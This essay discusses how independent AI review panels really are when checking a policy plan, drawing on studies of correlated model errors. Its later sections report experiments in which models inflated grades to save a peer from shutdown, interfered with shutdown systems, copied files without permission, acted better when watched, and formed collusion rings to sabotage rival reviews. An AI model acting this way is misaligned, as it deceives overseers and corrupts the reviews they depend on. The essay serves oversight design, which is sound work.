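One way to separate the two is to measure an item's difficulty by how much people disagree on it, as Kohli's data allow. Sorting the items into three levels of disagreement explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap on the main test, and ten levels explained 13.5%. Kohli also simulated ten people answering independently and estimated that they would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three tasks with human labels. That corresponds to error correlations of 0.08 to 0.17, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. Because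 the simulated people answered independently, their correlation can come only from some items being more ambiguous than others. Even on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 effective votes.

These human figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because the human majority defines the correct answer and so is never counted as wrong. Some of the models' "errors" were also readings that many people shared. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer.

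Errors in an answer key cause a different problem by making good models look as if they share mistakes. For example, two models might make independent mistakes and each know the true answer to 90% of ten-option questions. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, the models will often both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. When both are marked wrong, their answers will match 71% of the time, compared with 11% if the key were perfect. For two models that know only half the answers, the figure rises only from 11% to 14%.

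*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists faulty answer keys in MMLU-Pro, the source of the Hugging Face questions and of many that Goel and colleagues used. Faulty keys could therefore explain part of models' apparent rise in similarity as they become more capable. They probably can't explain the 42% agreement that Kim and colleagues found on the Hugging Face data, since many of those models were far below 90% accuracy. Results from Gorbett and colleagues also suggest that faulty keys aren't the main cause of shared errors. Across 15 models, the error correlation was 0.28 on carefully checked statements and 0.24 on their noisiest set of questions.

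### Do newer models differ?

Many of the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) covers newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though these are no longer the latest. Among 15 models from nine families, the average error correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Neither was lower than in Kohli's panel.

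Chen also tried 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models had predicted only about 2%. Some of the 17 may have wrong answer keys, which would also make every model appear to fail. But correlations between pairs also don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of all flaws, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as independent reviewers would. All three might miss the same quarter, or there might be no flaw that all three miss. Every pair has a correlation of 0 in both cases, so the ministry must also count the flaws that every reviewer misses.

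Results on other recent models are mixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models made correlated errors when marking against written criteria, and that the correlation persisted with each vendor's more capable models. The correlation might come from shared training, ambiguous criteria or disagreement between the human markers, but the data could not separate these causes. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed with one another at 0.58 to 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper concludes that the judges are not redundant, but the figures include agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones.

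The clearest exception is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Most models' scores were highly correlated (0.90 on average), but the correlation between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, was only 0.12. Kohli found the highest correlation between models from these same two companies. The result doesn't outweigh the larger studies because it comes from few tasks and a different measure, but it suggests that the correlation between two models may differ from one kind of work to another.

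### From short answers to written reviews

A model reviewing the ministry's water plan would have to find flaws without a list of possible ones to choose from, which seems to make shared failures more common. When Chen gave models 79 difficult science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, there were 10 that no model got right. Part of the reason is that options let some models guess correctly. Average accuracy also fell from 66% to 51% without them.

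Different models also tend to make similar errors in numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of unknown quantities, which anyone checking the yield of a water purchase needs to make. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.59 on the main set of questions and between 0.37 and 0.60 across the four sets tested. At 0.59, thirty models would be equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

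Policy review also requires predicting what will work. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had models predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something on different users to see which does better. Two judges with different models or instructions agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the real results. Sixteen votes were equivalent to only about 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones, and splitting them between two models instead of using one made no clear difference. The predictions were scored against what users did, so human labels can't explain the similarity.

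The closest evidence on written criticism comes from scientific peer review. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) compared pairs of reviews of the same paper, listing the problems each reviewer raised and measuring what share of the shorter list also appeared in the other. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, this overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 meeting to 21.3% for 2027. In those years, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews. That gap is too small to explain the whole rise, unless the detector missed many AI-written reviews.

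An overlap of 21% leaves most points in one review unmatched in the other, which seems encouraging for a panel that lists flaws, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers miss the same flaw. Five reviewers could raise 30 different objections to the farm-water purchase and all overlook the aquifer. If all five reported the aquifer, their reviews would overlap more and the official would be better off.

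Panels can do better with good reference material. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark for German law exams, cites a study in which three models' pooled marks on exam scripts agreed more closely with experts' marks than the best single model's did. The improvement reached 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, when the models had the full grading context. A policy has no answer key, but well records and a hydrology checklist could partly substitute for one.

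None of these studies planted flaws in policy proposals and counted how many the whole panel missed. Until someone does, an error correlation of about 0.4 is a reasonable starting assumption for reviewers from different companies. At that correlation, if each reviewer misses 20% of flaws, two reviewers would both miss about 10% of all flaws, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent.

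## Whether choosing different models or roles makes a panel diverse

Reviewers from different companies are far from independent, but a panel from one company could be even less so. The ministry could also vary its panel by giving the reviewers different values to defend, roles to play or documents to read. Any of these changes will make the reviews look different, but the official also needs to know whether it makes every reviewer less likely to miss the same flaw.

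### Different developers

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly released models from five families judge whether claims were true. The claims came from five datasets and ranged from simple facts about cities to statements about film reviews. To compare families, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a claim). They trained two kinds of probe and got these averages:

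| | Both models from one family | Models from different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, second probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families made errors less correlated, but it barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. With the second probe, this false agreement rose slightly. One reason is that two families had only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, mixing families lowered false agreement by about one percentage point with the first probe and not at all with the second. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they shared a developer.

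The formula for false agreement explains why. About half of the false agreement came from the product of the two error rates, which would remain even if the errors were independent. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. Lowering their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of flaws that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. The ministry would gain as much by leaving the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each reviewer's miss rate to 17.3%.

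Choosing the least correlated pair can therefore result in more false claims being accepted. On the simple facts, that pair jointly accepted 4.9% of the false claims, while the best pair accepted 0.6%. On questions about a short passage, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose extra mistakes outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

These models judged fixed claims, which is simpler than criticising a plan. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) comes closer to the ministry's task. It compared outside review, by a different model, with review by the same model in a fresh session, using F1, a score that is high only if a reviewer catches most errors and raises few false alarms. The best outside reviewer scored 32.3% and the fresh session 28.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. A lightweight outside reviewer scored 24.0%, below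 the 27.1% for ordinary self-review. The gap between the two outside reviewers is not firmly established either, but it again suggests that a reviewer's ability matters more than its maker.

The results in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) are more favourable to mixed panels. On seven reasoning benchmarks, agreement among models from several families picked out correct answers more often than a single model did when judging its own candidate answers. The advantage ranged from 1.7 to 26.7 percentage points in one set of tests, and a panel of three open models kept most of it. This is a good reason not to let a model approve its own plan, but it is weaker evidence of how much a fifth company's model would add to a panel that already has models from four.

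### Certifying some shared errors without an answer key

To measure false agreement directly, the ministry would have to know which claims in a plan are false. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking each reviewer about a claim and, separately, its opposite, worded so that exactly one is true. In one pair, the claims are that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A reviewer that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two reviewers each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, and the ministry can count this shared error without knowing which claim is false.

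Suppose two reviewers judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, they also both accept the true claim, so the check certifies a false agreement of at least 6%. In the other four, both reject the true claim. Their verdicts then look exactly like those of two reviewers who got the pair right, and the check can't count them. In general,

$$C \;\le\; P(\text{both accept the false claim}) \;\le\; U$$

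where $C$ is the share of pairs in which both reviewers accept both claims, and $U$ is the share in which they both accept at least one claim in common. Without an answer key or further assumptions, nobody can tighten either limit. The upper one is of little use, because two perfect reviewers would agree on the true claim in every pair, which makes $U$ 100%.

The researchers also applied the check to the models' own yes-or-no answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, while the check certified between 2% and 11%.

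The ministry could ask each reviewer, in separate sessions, whether the farm-water purchase would deliver at least 35 million cubic metres a year and whether it would deliver less than that. This would expose reviewers that agree with whatever they read. But five reviewers that had all overlooked the aquifer would accept the first statement, reject the second and pass the check. The more consistent a reviewer is, the fewer of its errors the check can find. Somebody also has to write statements that are exact opposites. "The purchase will raise food prices" and "the purchase will lower food prices" would both be false if prices did not change, and the guarantee would then fail.

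### Different values

Using different models has a clearer effect when a panel disagrees about what matters rather than what is true. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) ran 120 policy deliberations with a simulation called the AI Council. In each, three models argued for three policy options, criticised the alternatives and answered criticism. Seven evaluators read the whole debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings. Each was told to judge by an assigned value, such as security, simplicity or performance.

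In 50 of the deliberations, one small model, Mistral-7B, played every part. In the other 70, each evaluator ran on a different small model. Sela then measured first-choice concentration, which is 0 for a perfectly even split and 100% for a unanimous vote. If the most popular option gets $v$ of the seven votes, the concentration is

$$\frac{v - 7/3}{7 - 7/3}$$

The formula printed in the paper rounds 7/3 down to 2, but the paper's listed values match the unrounded version. One scenario, on child welfare, had three options: intensive help for families, placing children outside the home, and standard practice. The other, on housing, had rent control, looser building rules, and public housing. The last row of the table is a calculation added for comparison.

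| Evaluators | Concentration, child welfare | Concentration, housing |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all seven | 70.9% | 46.0% |
| A different model for each | 46.1% | 22.9% |
| Different models, weighted by coherence | 40.8% | 26.6% |
| Seven random votes | 28.8% | 28.8% |

Using different models reduced the average size of the largest group of evaluators from 5.6 to 4.5 in the child welfare scenario and from 4.5 to 3.4 in the housing scenario. Intensive help for families still won 32 of 35 child welfare deliberations. But public housing, which won 23 of the 25 housing deliberations with a single model, won only 12 of the 35 with different models, where rent control won 15. An official who consulted only the Mistral panel would have seen a near-consensus that came largely from the choice of model.

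A low concentration doesn't show that the evaluators reasoned well, since the mixed housing panel spread its votes more evenly than random voting would. Sela therefore tested coherence by having Claude Sonnet 4 read each evaluator's reasoning, without its ranking, and score how well the reasoning followed from the assigned value. Sela then gave low scorers less weight. In the child welfare scenario, the low scorers mostly sided with the majority, so the weighting reduced concentration. In housing, the highest scorers mostly favoured looser building rules, so the weighting strengthened that group and raised concentration slightly. The weighting also changed the overall winner in 19 of the 35 deliberations. A ministry that filtered out weak reviews could therefore unintentionally change which plan looked best.

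Three of the seven evaluators were assigned the same value, security, but ran on different models. In the child welfare scenario, one of them had an average coherence score of about 0.97, while another averaged about 0.59 and often argued from performance instead of security. Some of the variety therefore came from models failing to follow their instructions. The experiment also had only one baseline model, and Sela had matched each model in the mixed version to a value, so better matching may explain part of the effect.

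Neither scenario had a right answer, and no evaluator was looking for an error. The experiment gives good reason to expect that a mixed panel would show the official the conflict between farm labourers' jobs and water for city households. But it is no evidence that the panel would notice the aquifer, because seven evaluators can prefer three different plans and still all believe that the purchase yields 40 million cubic metres.

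Sela also tried letting evaluators read one another's criticisms. When faced with several persuasive arguments, they moved to whichever option nobody had criticised. Later, one relevant counterargument was enough to make them switch. The evaluators were models with about eight billion parameters, and larger ones may weigh arguments better, but the result supports having reviewers record a judgement before they see anyone else's.

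### Different roles

Assigning roles costs much less than buying more models, since it takes only a few lines of instructions. TRUST, a system for assessing political statements, uses both different roles and different models. A critical advocate looks for weaknesses in a statement, a balanced one weighs the evidence on both sides, and a charitable one looks for what is legitimate in it. Each runs on a different company's model and scores the statement's factual argument, its respect for opponents and its emotional appeal. Fixed rules turn the scores into a grade from A to E. If their scores differ too much, the advocates go through a second round.

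*When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) tested whether the advocates kept to their roles on 30 English statements. A separate model, Mistral Large, classified 450 of their explanations by role. The critical advocate matched its role 80% of the time and the balanced one 89%, but the charitable one, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched only 10% of the time. The reported average drift implies that about 46% of the charitable advocate's explanations were classified as critical and 44% as balanced.

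The instructions were part of the problem, because they gave the results of a fact-check priority over the role. Dietrich rewrote them to tell the charitable advocate to look for a valid core even in a statement that the fact-check contradicted. With the new instructions, Claude kept to the role 39% of the time, and Mistral Large, tried in its place, did so 67% of the time. Whether Claude kept to the role depended almost entirely on how it had scored the statement's facts. It was charitable to all the statements it scored as factually sound, about half of those it scored as neutral, and none of those it scored as distorted.

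The critical role had the opposite problem. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed critical in 78% of cases where it scored the statement as distorted, but never where it gave a neutral or positive score. A critic that won't attack a sound plan does give the ministry fewer false alarms. But the farm-water purchase looks sound to a reviewer that has missed the aquifer. The critical role would then be most likely to fail where the ministry needs it most, on a plan with a well-hidden flaw.

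Dietrich used a model rather than people to identify the roles. In the comparison with Claude, Mistral Large was classifying its own writing, so part of its 28-point lead may come from a bias toward its own style. A related study, *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026), examined whether TRUST's advocates favour a peer's score when the model that gave it is identified.

Models that keep to different roles can still make the same mistakes. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) measured this directly, using three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. For each of 1,950 claims from six datasets, all three read the same evidence and decided whether it supported the claim. The overall error correlation was 0.52 between the sceptic and the advocate, 0.65 between the sceptic and the expert, and 0.86 between the advocate and the expert.

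Using the average of these figures, the three reviewers are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. Kohli's panel of nine judges was equivalent to about two, and three reviewers with the same average correlation as that panel would be equivalent to 1.7. The tasks differed, and Ji's agents also discussed each claim, which may have made their errors more alike. Still, the comparison suggests that assigning different roles is a poor substitute for using different models.

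The sceptic was the most useful of the three. Its error correlation with the advocate fell to 0.29 on one set of Wikipedia claims and 0.38 on scientific claims. However, the panel decided by majority, so the advocate and the expert could outvote the sceptic even when it detected something they missed. The ministry should pass every objection to the official if it includes a sceptic.

Ji also checked whether better-written roles would help. An automated search produced seven alternative sets of instructions, and Ji tested them and the original on 120 new claims. The best set raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, but only because the panel answered seven claims on which it had previously abstained. The panel was wrong on 49 of the claims under all eight sets.

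A role can also just make a reviewer easier or harder to satisfy. In *SLMJury*, instructions to be lenient lowered one small judge's accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, because it began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. Instructions to be strict lowered another small judge's accuracy by 11.9 points, because it began to doubt correct solutions. The best judges barely changed under any of six roles. A ministry that fears misses more than false alarms might still want a strict reviewer, but this would change the balance between the two kinds of error rather than add an independent opinion.

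### Different information

Giving a reviewer a role doesn't give it facts it hasn't read. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and varied the evidence. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini forecast real events from up to 20 documents per question. All three read the most relevant half, and each also received a private share of the rest. They then exchanged arguments, along with any documents they cited, and forecast again.

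A simple model shows why this could help. If a share $w$ of each agent's error comes from the common documents and the rest from its private ones, the error correlation is

$$r = \frac{w^2\sigma_c^2}{w^2\sigma_c^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_p^2}$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_p^2$ are the variances of the errors from common and private documents. If the variances are equal, the correlation is 1 when the agents share everything and 0.5 when $w$ is one half. This is optimistic, because it assumes that errors from different private documents are unrelated, and copies of one model may misread different documents in the same way.

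Li and colleagues scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. When all the agents read the same evidence, they scored 0.182 on 250 questions from a prediction market and 0.243 on 231 questions from another collection. Dividing the evidence among them improved the scores to 0.165 and 0.221. Always forecasting the average rate of "yes" would have scored 0.178 and 0.229, so the agents beat this baseline only when the evidence was divided. After one round of discussion, disagreement among the agents that read the same evidence had fallen by about three quarters, and their errors were almost perfectly correlated.

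Dividing the evidence doesn't explain all of the improvement, however, because the agents that shared everything had also seen one another's probabilities. When the researchers hid these and let the agents exchange only arguments and citations, the score on the prediction-market questions improved to 0.165 even though the evidence wasn't divided. On the other collection, dividing the evidence still helped.

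The ministry shouldn't copy this arrangement without changes, because blind review would keep each reviewer's private documents from the others. Suppose a reviewer with the well records has a 60% chance of noticing the double counting, and a reviewer without them has no chance. If only one reviewer has the records, the panel catches the flaw 60% of the time. If all five have them and miss the flaw independently, the panel catches it 99% of the time, and even if they always miss it together, the rate is still 60%. Every reviewer should receive any document the ministry already knows is important. Dividing the evidence makes more sense for an archive too large for any one reviewer to read carefully, especially if there is a second round in which reviewers cite what they found.

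### How similar the written reviews are

AI reviewers also tend to write alike, even when they come from different companies. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A detector had labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. The study converted each review into numbers that represent its content and wording, then compared reviews of different papers on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. The AI-generated reviews were slightly more alike, with an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 among the others, which included human reviews written with AI help.

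The gap in similarity between AI and conference reviews was much larger in a simulation with 60 of the papers. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the conference's own reviews. Across different papers, the average was 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude, compared with 0.470 for the conference's reviews. Some of the similarity came from stock questions. For example, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. But the gap widened when the researchers compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so polite summaries don't explain it. The AI reviewers' scores also correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. All the simulated reviewers had the same instructions, and more varied instructions might have produced more varied reviews.

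Similar wording doesn't prove that reviewers overlook the same flaws, but another experiment in the paper found a weakness they do share. The researchers had a model rewrite each paper without adding new experiments. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewer, the rewritten papers scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. OpenAI's models did the rewriting, and Claude tended to raise its scores less than OpenAI's reviewers did. Using a reviewer from another developer therefore reduced the problem without removing it. A generator with a persuasive style could likewise get better reviews from much of a mixed panel.

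### What a buyer could measure

A seller could truthfully advertise a panel of reviewers from five companies, with five roles and five areas of expertise, even if all five missed the same flaws. The ministry should therefore test a panel on known flaws before relying on it. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes such a test for factual claims. The method deliberately corrupts claims, counts how often several judges miss the same corruption, and sends risky approvals for a further check against evidence.

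The ministry could do this with its old plans, leaving some unchanged and altering others so that they count water twice, omit a cost or misstate a law. It should record which reviewer caught which flaw, because average scores would hide the overlap. Suppose the best reviewer misses 20 of 100 planted flaws. Another company's model might catch 9 of those 20, while a second run of the best reviewer catches 6 and a run of it with a hydrology checklist catches 12. The ministry should then add the checklist run first, even though it brings no new company onto the panel. It can test a role by checking whether a model catches more flaws as a critic than with plain instructions. It also has to count false alarms on the unchanged plans, since a reviewer that objects to everything would catch every flaw.

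If the whole panel misses 10 of the 100 flaws, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, so the ministry couldn't tell a slightly better panel from a slightly worse one. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than real ones. Real mistakes that earlier human reviewers overlooked would make a harder test, if the models haven't already read about them.

For a new plan, the ministry can ask each reviewer to solve the central problem before it sees the generator's answer. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested this with two judges on a handful of small tasks. On one task, the more expensive judge found a correct solution in only one of three attempts, and it praised a solution with a version of its own mistake. The cheaper judge succeeded all three times and was not misled by that solution. Testing cost about 15 pence for the more expensive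 judge and 3 pence for the cheaper one.

In the farm-water case, the ministry would give each reviewer the well records and ask how much extra water the city would get if farmers upstream sold 40 million cubic metres. A hydrologist would need to work out the correct answer, about 27 million, only once. A reviewer that answers 40 million is unlikely to object when the plan gives the same figure. If all five reviewers answer 40 million, the ministry needs the hydrologist to review the plan as well.

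## Whether AI reviewers go easy on other AI systems

A reviewer may correctly work out that the farm-water purchase yields 27 million cubic metres and still approve a plan that assumes 40 million. It could be protecting the generator from the consequences of a bad review, marking generously because the plan resembles its own writing, or keeping to an agreement with the generator. Experiments have shown both leniency towards another model and a preference for familiar text. There is much less evidence that reviewers make agreements unprompted.

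### Grading a peer that faces shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, reports the main experiment on leniency. The researchers placed a model at a fictional company, OpenBrain, and gave it routine work. If the model did the work honestly, the company would shut down another AI model, its "peer". Nobody told the model to protect the peer.

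Two of the tasks resemble review. In one, the model read twelve months of the peer's revenue and costs and graded the peer from A to C. The peer had lost money consistently, so it deserved a C, which meant shutdown. In the other, the model marked 20 of the peer's answers, and the company's policy was to shut down any agent whose average was below 80% (90% in some versions). The peer's answers deserved a lower average than that. Some answers were about maths, science and facts, and others were word associations that the model had to mark for creativity. Marking the word associations is closer to policy review, because there is no answer key and a generous mark is hard to dispute.

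A follow-up by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the design in detail. The model first read a memory file about 47 rounds of economic games it had supposedly played with the peer. In such games both players gain by cooperating, but each can exploit the other. The file had three versions, with trust scores of 9.5 out of 10 for a "good" peer, 5.2 for a "neutral" one and 2.1 for a "bad" one. In one game, for example, both players had cooperated in 14 of 15 rounds when the peer was good, but in only two of 15 when it was bad. The games were unrelated to the grading, so a good history was no reason to expect better work from the peer.

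A model may also overrate poor work because it is bad at marking. To allow for this, the researchers ran the same tasks without mentioning a shutdown policy, and calculated

$$\text{extra inflation} = \frac{\text{inflated grades with the policy}}{\text{runs with the policy}} - \frac{\text{inflated grades without it}}{\text{runs without it}}$$

where an inflated grade is one that lifts the peer above the shutdown threshold. If a reviewer passed failing work in 30% of runs with the policy and 10% without it, the extra inflation would be 20 percentage points. The subtraction isolates the effect of the threatened shutdown, but a ministry using that reviewer would have to live with the full 30%.

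The researchers tested two models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), two from Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Flash), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three open models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). All eight protected their peers in some way, even peers with a bad history, though they protected cooperative peers more strongly. Besides inflating grades, models interfered with shutdown systems, copied other models' files without permission, and behaved better when they believed people were watching.

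The paper's headline rate of "up to 99%" is the highest rate for any of these behaviours. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports rates of 99.7% for interfering with shutdown and 97% for copying files. Neither rate measures how often a reviewer would inflate a grade.

The models also differed in how openly they protected a peer. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and noted in its written reasoning that this would lift the peer above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused some tasks, calling the shutdown "unethical" and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal inconveniences the ministry, but the official knows that the plan still needs a review. A fluent explanation of why 40 million cubic metres is a reasonable estimate would be much harder to catch.

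Some models may not go easy on other AI systems. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang put shutdown decisions to GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, and found that some overrode the decision, some refused on principle and some complied fully. Mentioning a peer also changed how models judged themselves. When evaluating itself, GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1% of runs if no peer was mentioned and in 43% if one was. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. This supports Drexler's advice to tell each model little about the others, because even a seemingly irrelevant detail about another model can change a verdict.

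### The same test with a human employee

A replication later in 2026 tested five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer. It covered only behaviours for which the original study had found a statistically significant effect. In most scenarios, the models again protected a peer more when their history with it was better. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of their original rates, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

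Google may have changed something in the meantime. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash on their own unchanged setup, their results also differed from the ones they had published. A ministry that tests a reviewer in spring could therefore be using a different model under the same name by autumn, so it would have to repeat the test from time to time.

Unlike the original study, the replication also tested a version that kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee, whom the company would fire for a low score. Across four models, protection of the employee did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. A separate model that read their reports identified the subject as a person at least 99.8% of the time, so the four models had noticed the change.

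This equal protection weakens the idea that AI systems are loyal to their own kind. Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models might be acting out of concern for a fellow AI rather than from self-interest alone. If that concern were special to AI, the models should have protected the AI more than the employee. The result fits better with a general reluctance to cause serious harm, which safety training may have taken too far. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai offered the related explanation that models learn from human writing and "humans are protective by default".

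A reviewer with this reluctance is still unreliable, and the ministry should expect it to be lenient about people's work too. It might overlook the aquifer in a junior official's plan if it knew the official's job depended on the review. Hiding that an AI wrote the plan would then do little good unless the ministry also hid what would happen to the author.

The comparison doesn't prove that the models treat humans and AI exactly alike. With 50 runs in each condition and rates near one half, the margin of error on a difference is about 20 percentage points either way. The models could also favor their own family over other AI systems, which a comparison with humans would not detect. In the standard version of the experiment, the model and its peer belonged to the same family, with names such as "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2".

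Some newer models seem to favour their own family. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) observed how five models treated other models in seven settings, for instance whether they supported an agent that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for their own family than for others. The researchers call this *apparent* regard because they couldn't establish what caused it. Being considerate is also different from giving an inflated grade, but the finding is still a reason not to tell a reviewer that a proposal came from a model in its own family.

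The replication also tested five sizes of one open model, Qwen3.5. The larger versions tended to protect their peers less, though the decline wasn't steady. This gives some hope that leniency won't automatically grow with capability. These models had nothing to gain from protecting their peers, so the result has little bearing on Yudkowsky's argument about systems that cooperate because they expect to gain from it.

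More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protect them less, so it was not a reliable fix. When Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions, its written reasoning nearly always acknowledged the conflict and justified going ahead. A hydrology checklist might help a reviewer that fails to notice the aquifer, but it would not correct one that knowingly breaks its instructions.

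### Did the scenario produce the behaviour?

Some critics quoted by Axios think the results may reflect the experiment's design more than cooperation between AIs. The models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute objected to describing them in human terms, and thought the more robust view was that "models are just doing weird things".

The design gives these critics some support. The memory file contains little except how far the model can trust one particular peer, and the task then puts that peer's survival at stake. A model that has learned from many stories could easily take this as a cue to play the role of a loyal friend. The standard instructions also encouraged independent action by telling the model to develop a plan and that it didn't need permission to complete its task.

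Google DeepMind had found that models in earlier experiments rarely resisted their own shutdown unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was. Song replied in an interview with Kahn that the prompts in the peer experiments contained no such language. In 16 runs of the team's follow-up, agents discovered that a supposed model file consisted almost entirely of zeros, and the researchers saw no major change in behaviour. However, a model that was playing along with a fictional scenario from the start might also carry on after noticing that the file was fake.

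"We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation," Potter wrote on X, and Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) describes "peer-preservation" as only a label for the observed behaviour. Potter and colleagues argue that the behaviour matters whatever its cause, because a monitor that protects its peers may be less likely to flag their failures.

Whatever the reviewers' motive, blind review removes most of the conditions in these scenarios. The reviewer isn't told which model wrote the plan, has no record of earlier dealings with that model, and has no reason to expect that the model will be shut down over one bad plan. This kind of leniency should therefore be weaker on a blind panel, though none of these experiments tested one. The ministry could also bring the problem back by accident, for example with a standing instruction that it will retire any drafting model that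 fails three reviews.

### Reviewers that compete with the author

Drexler proposes countering leniency by giving the models opposed objectives. The ministry could try a crude version of this by having several generators review one another's plans and advancing only the best one. Each generator would then benefit when the others' plans failed, so it would have little incentive to review them leniently.

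*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates what else such reviewers might do. It concerns large machine learning conferences, which now receive tens of thousands of papers and have begun to tie the right to submit or review to a researcher's record. A reviewer who gives a paper a low score therefore also holds back a competitor.

In 90 of the simulated conferences, language models made the decisions. Each conference had 50 agents that both wrote and reviewed papers over ten rounds, and about 27% of papers were accepted. A reviewer could report its honest score or, in some versions, commit *sabotage* by marking a rival's paper two levels lower. Some versions also had two "rings" of five agents, whose members knew they were allies and could give one another's papers the top score. A dishonest review had a 1% chance of an audit, which led to a two-round suspension. The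 table shows how often reviewers took an opportunity for sabotage when every author could submit the same number of papers:

| Reviewers | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| In a conference without rings | 12% | 14% |
| Outside the rings, in a conference with rings | 12% | 13% |
| In a ring, aiming for the whole ring's success | 75% | 30% |
| In a ring, aiming only for their own success | 39% | 26% |

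Rivalry alone led to sabotage in about one in eight opportunities. If five such rivals reviewed a sound desalination plan for the ministry, and each independently invented an objection 12% of the time, the official would receive at least one false alarm 47% of the time (1 − 0.88⁵). Honest mistakes would add to that. A rival would have a strong incentive to report the aquifer in the farm-water purchase, so reviewers might well miss fewer real problems, but the official would have to sort out more bad objections.

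Belonging to a ring made reviewers much more likely to commit sabotage, partly because they had more to gain. Suppose sabotage gets one accepted paper rejected, and 40 rejected papers are equally likely to take its place. A reviewer with one paper among the 40 gains 1/40 of an acceptance on average. If five allies have one paper each, and the reviewer counts their success as its own, the gain is five times as large for the same risk of an audit.

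That can't explain the last row of the table, where ring members aimed only for their own success but still sabotaged outsiders two to three times as often as other reviewers did. Simple programmed agents with the same goal showed no such effect. Being told they belonged to a group seems to have been enough to make the language models harsher towards everyone outside it.

Ring members gave an ally's paper the top score in about 95% of cases, even though they were competing for the same places and even when they aimed only for their own success. They may have hoped for favours in return, since the game was repeated. Whatever their reason, making reviewers compete does not rule out collusion between them.

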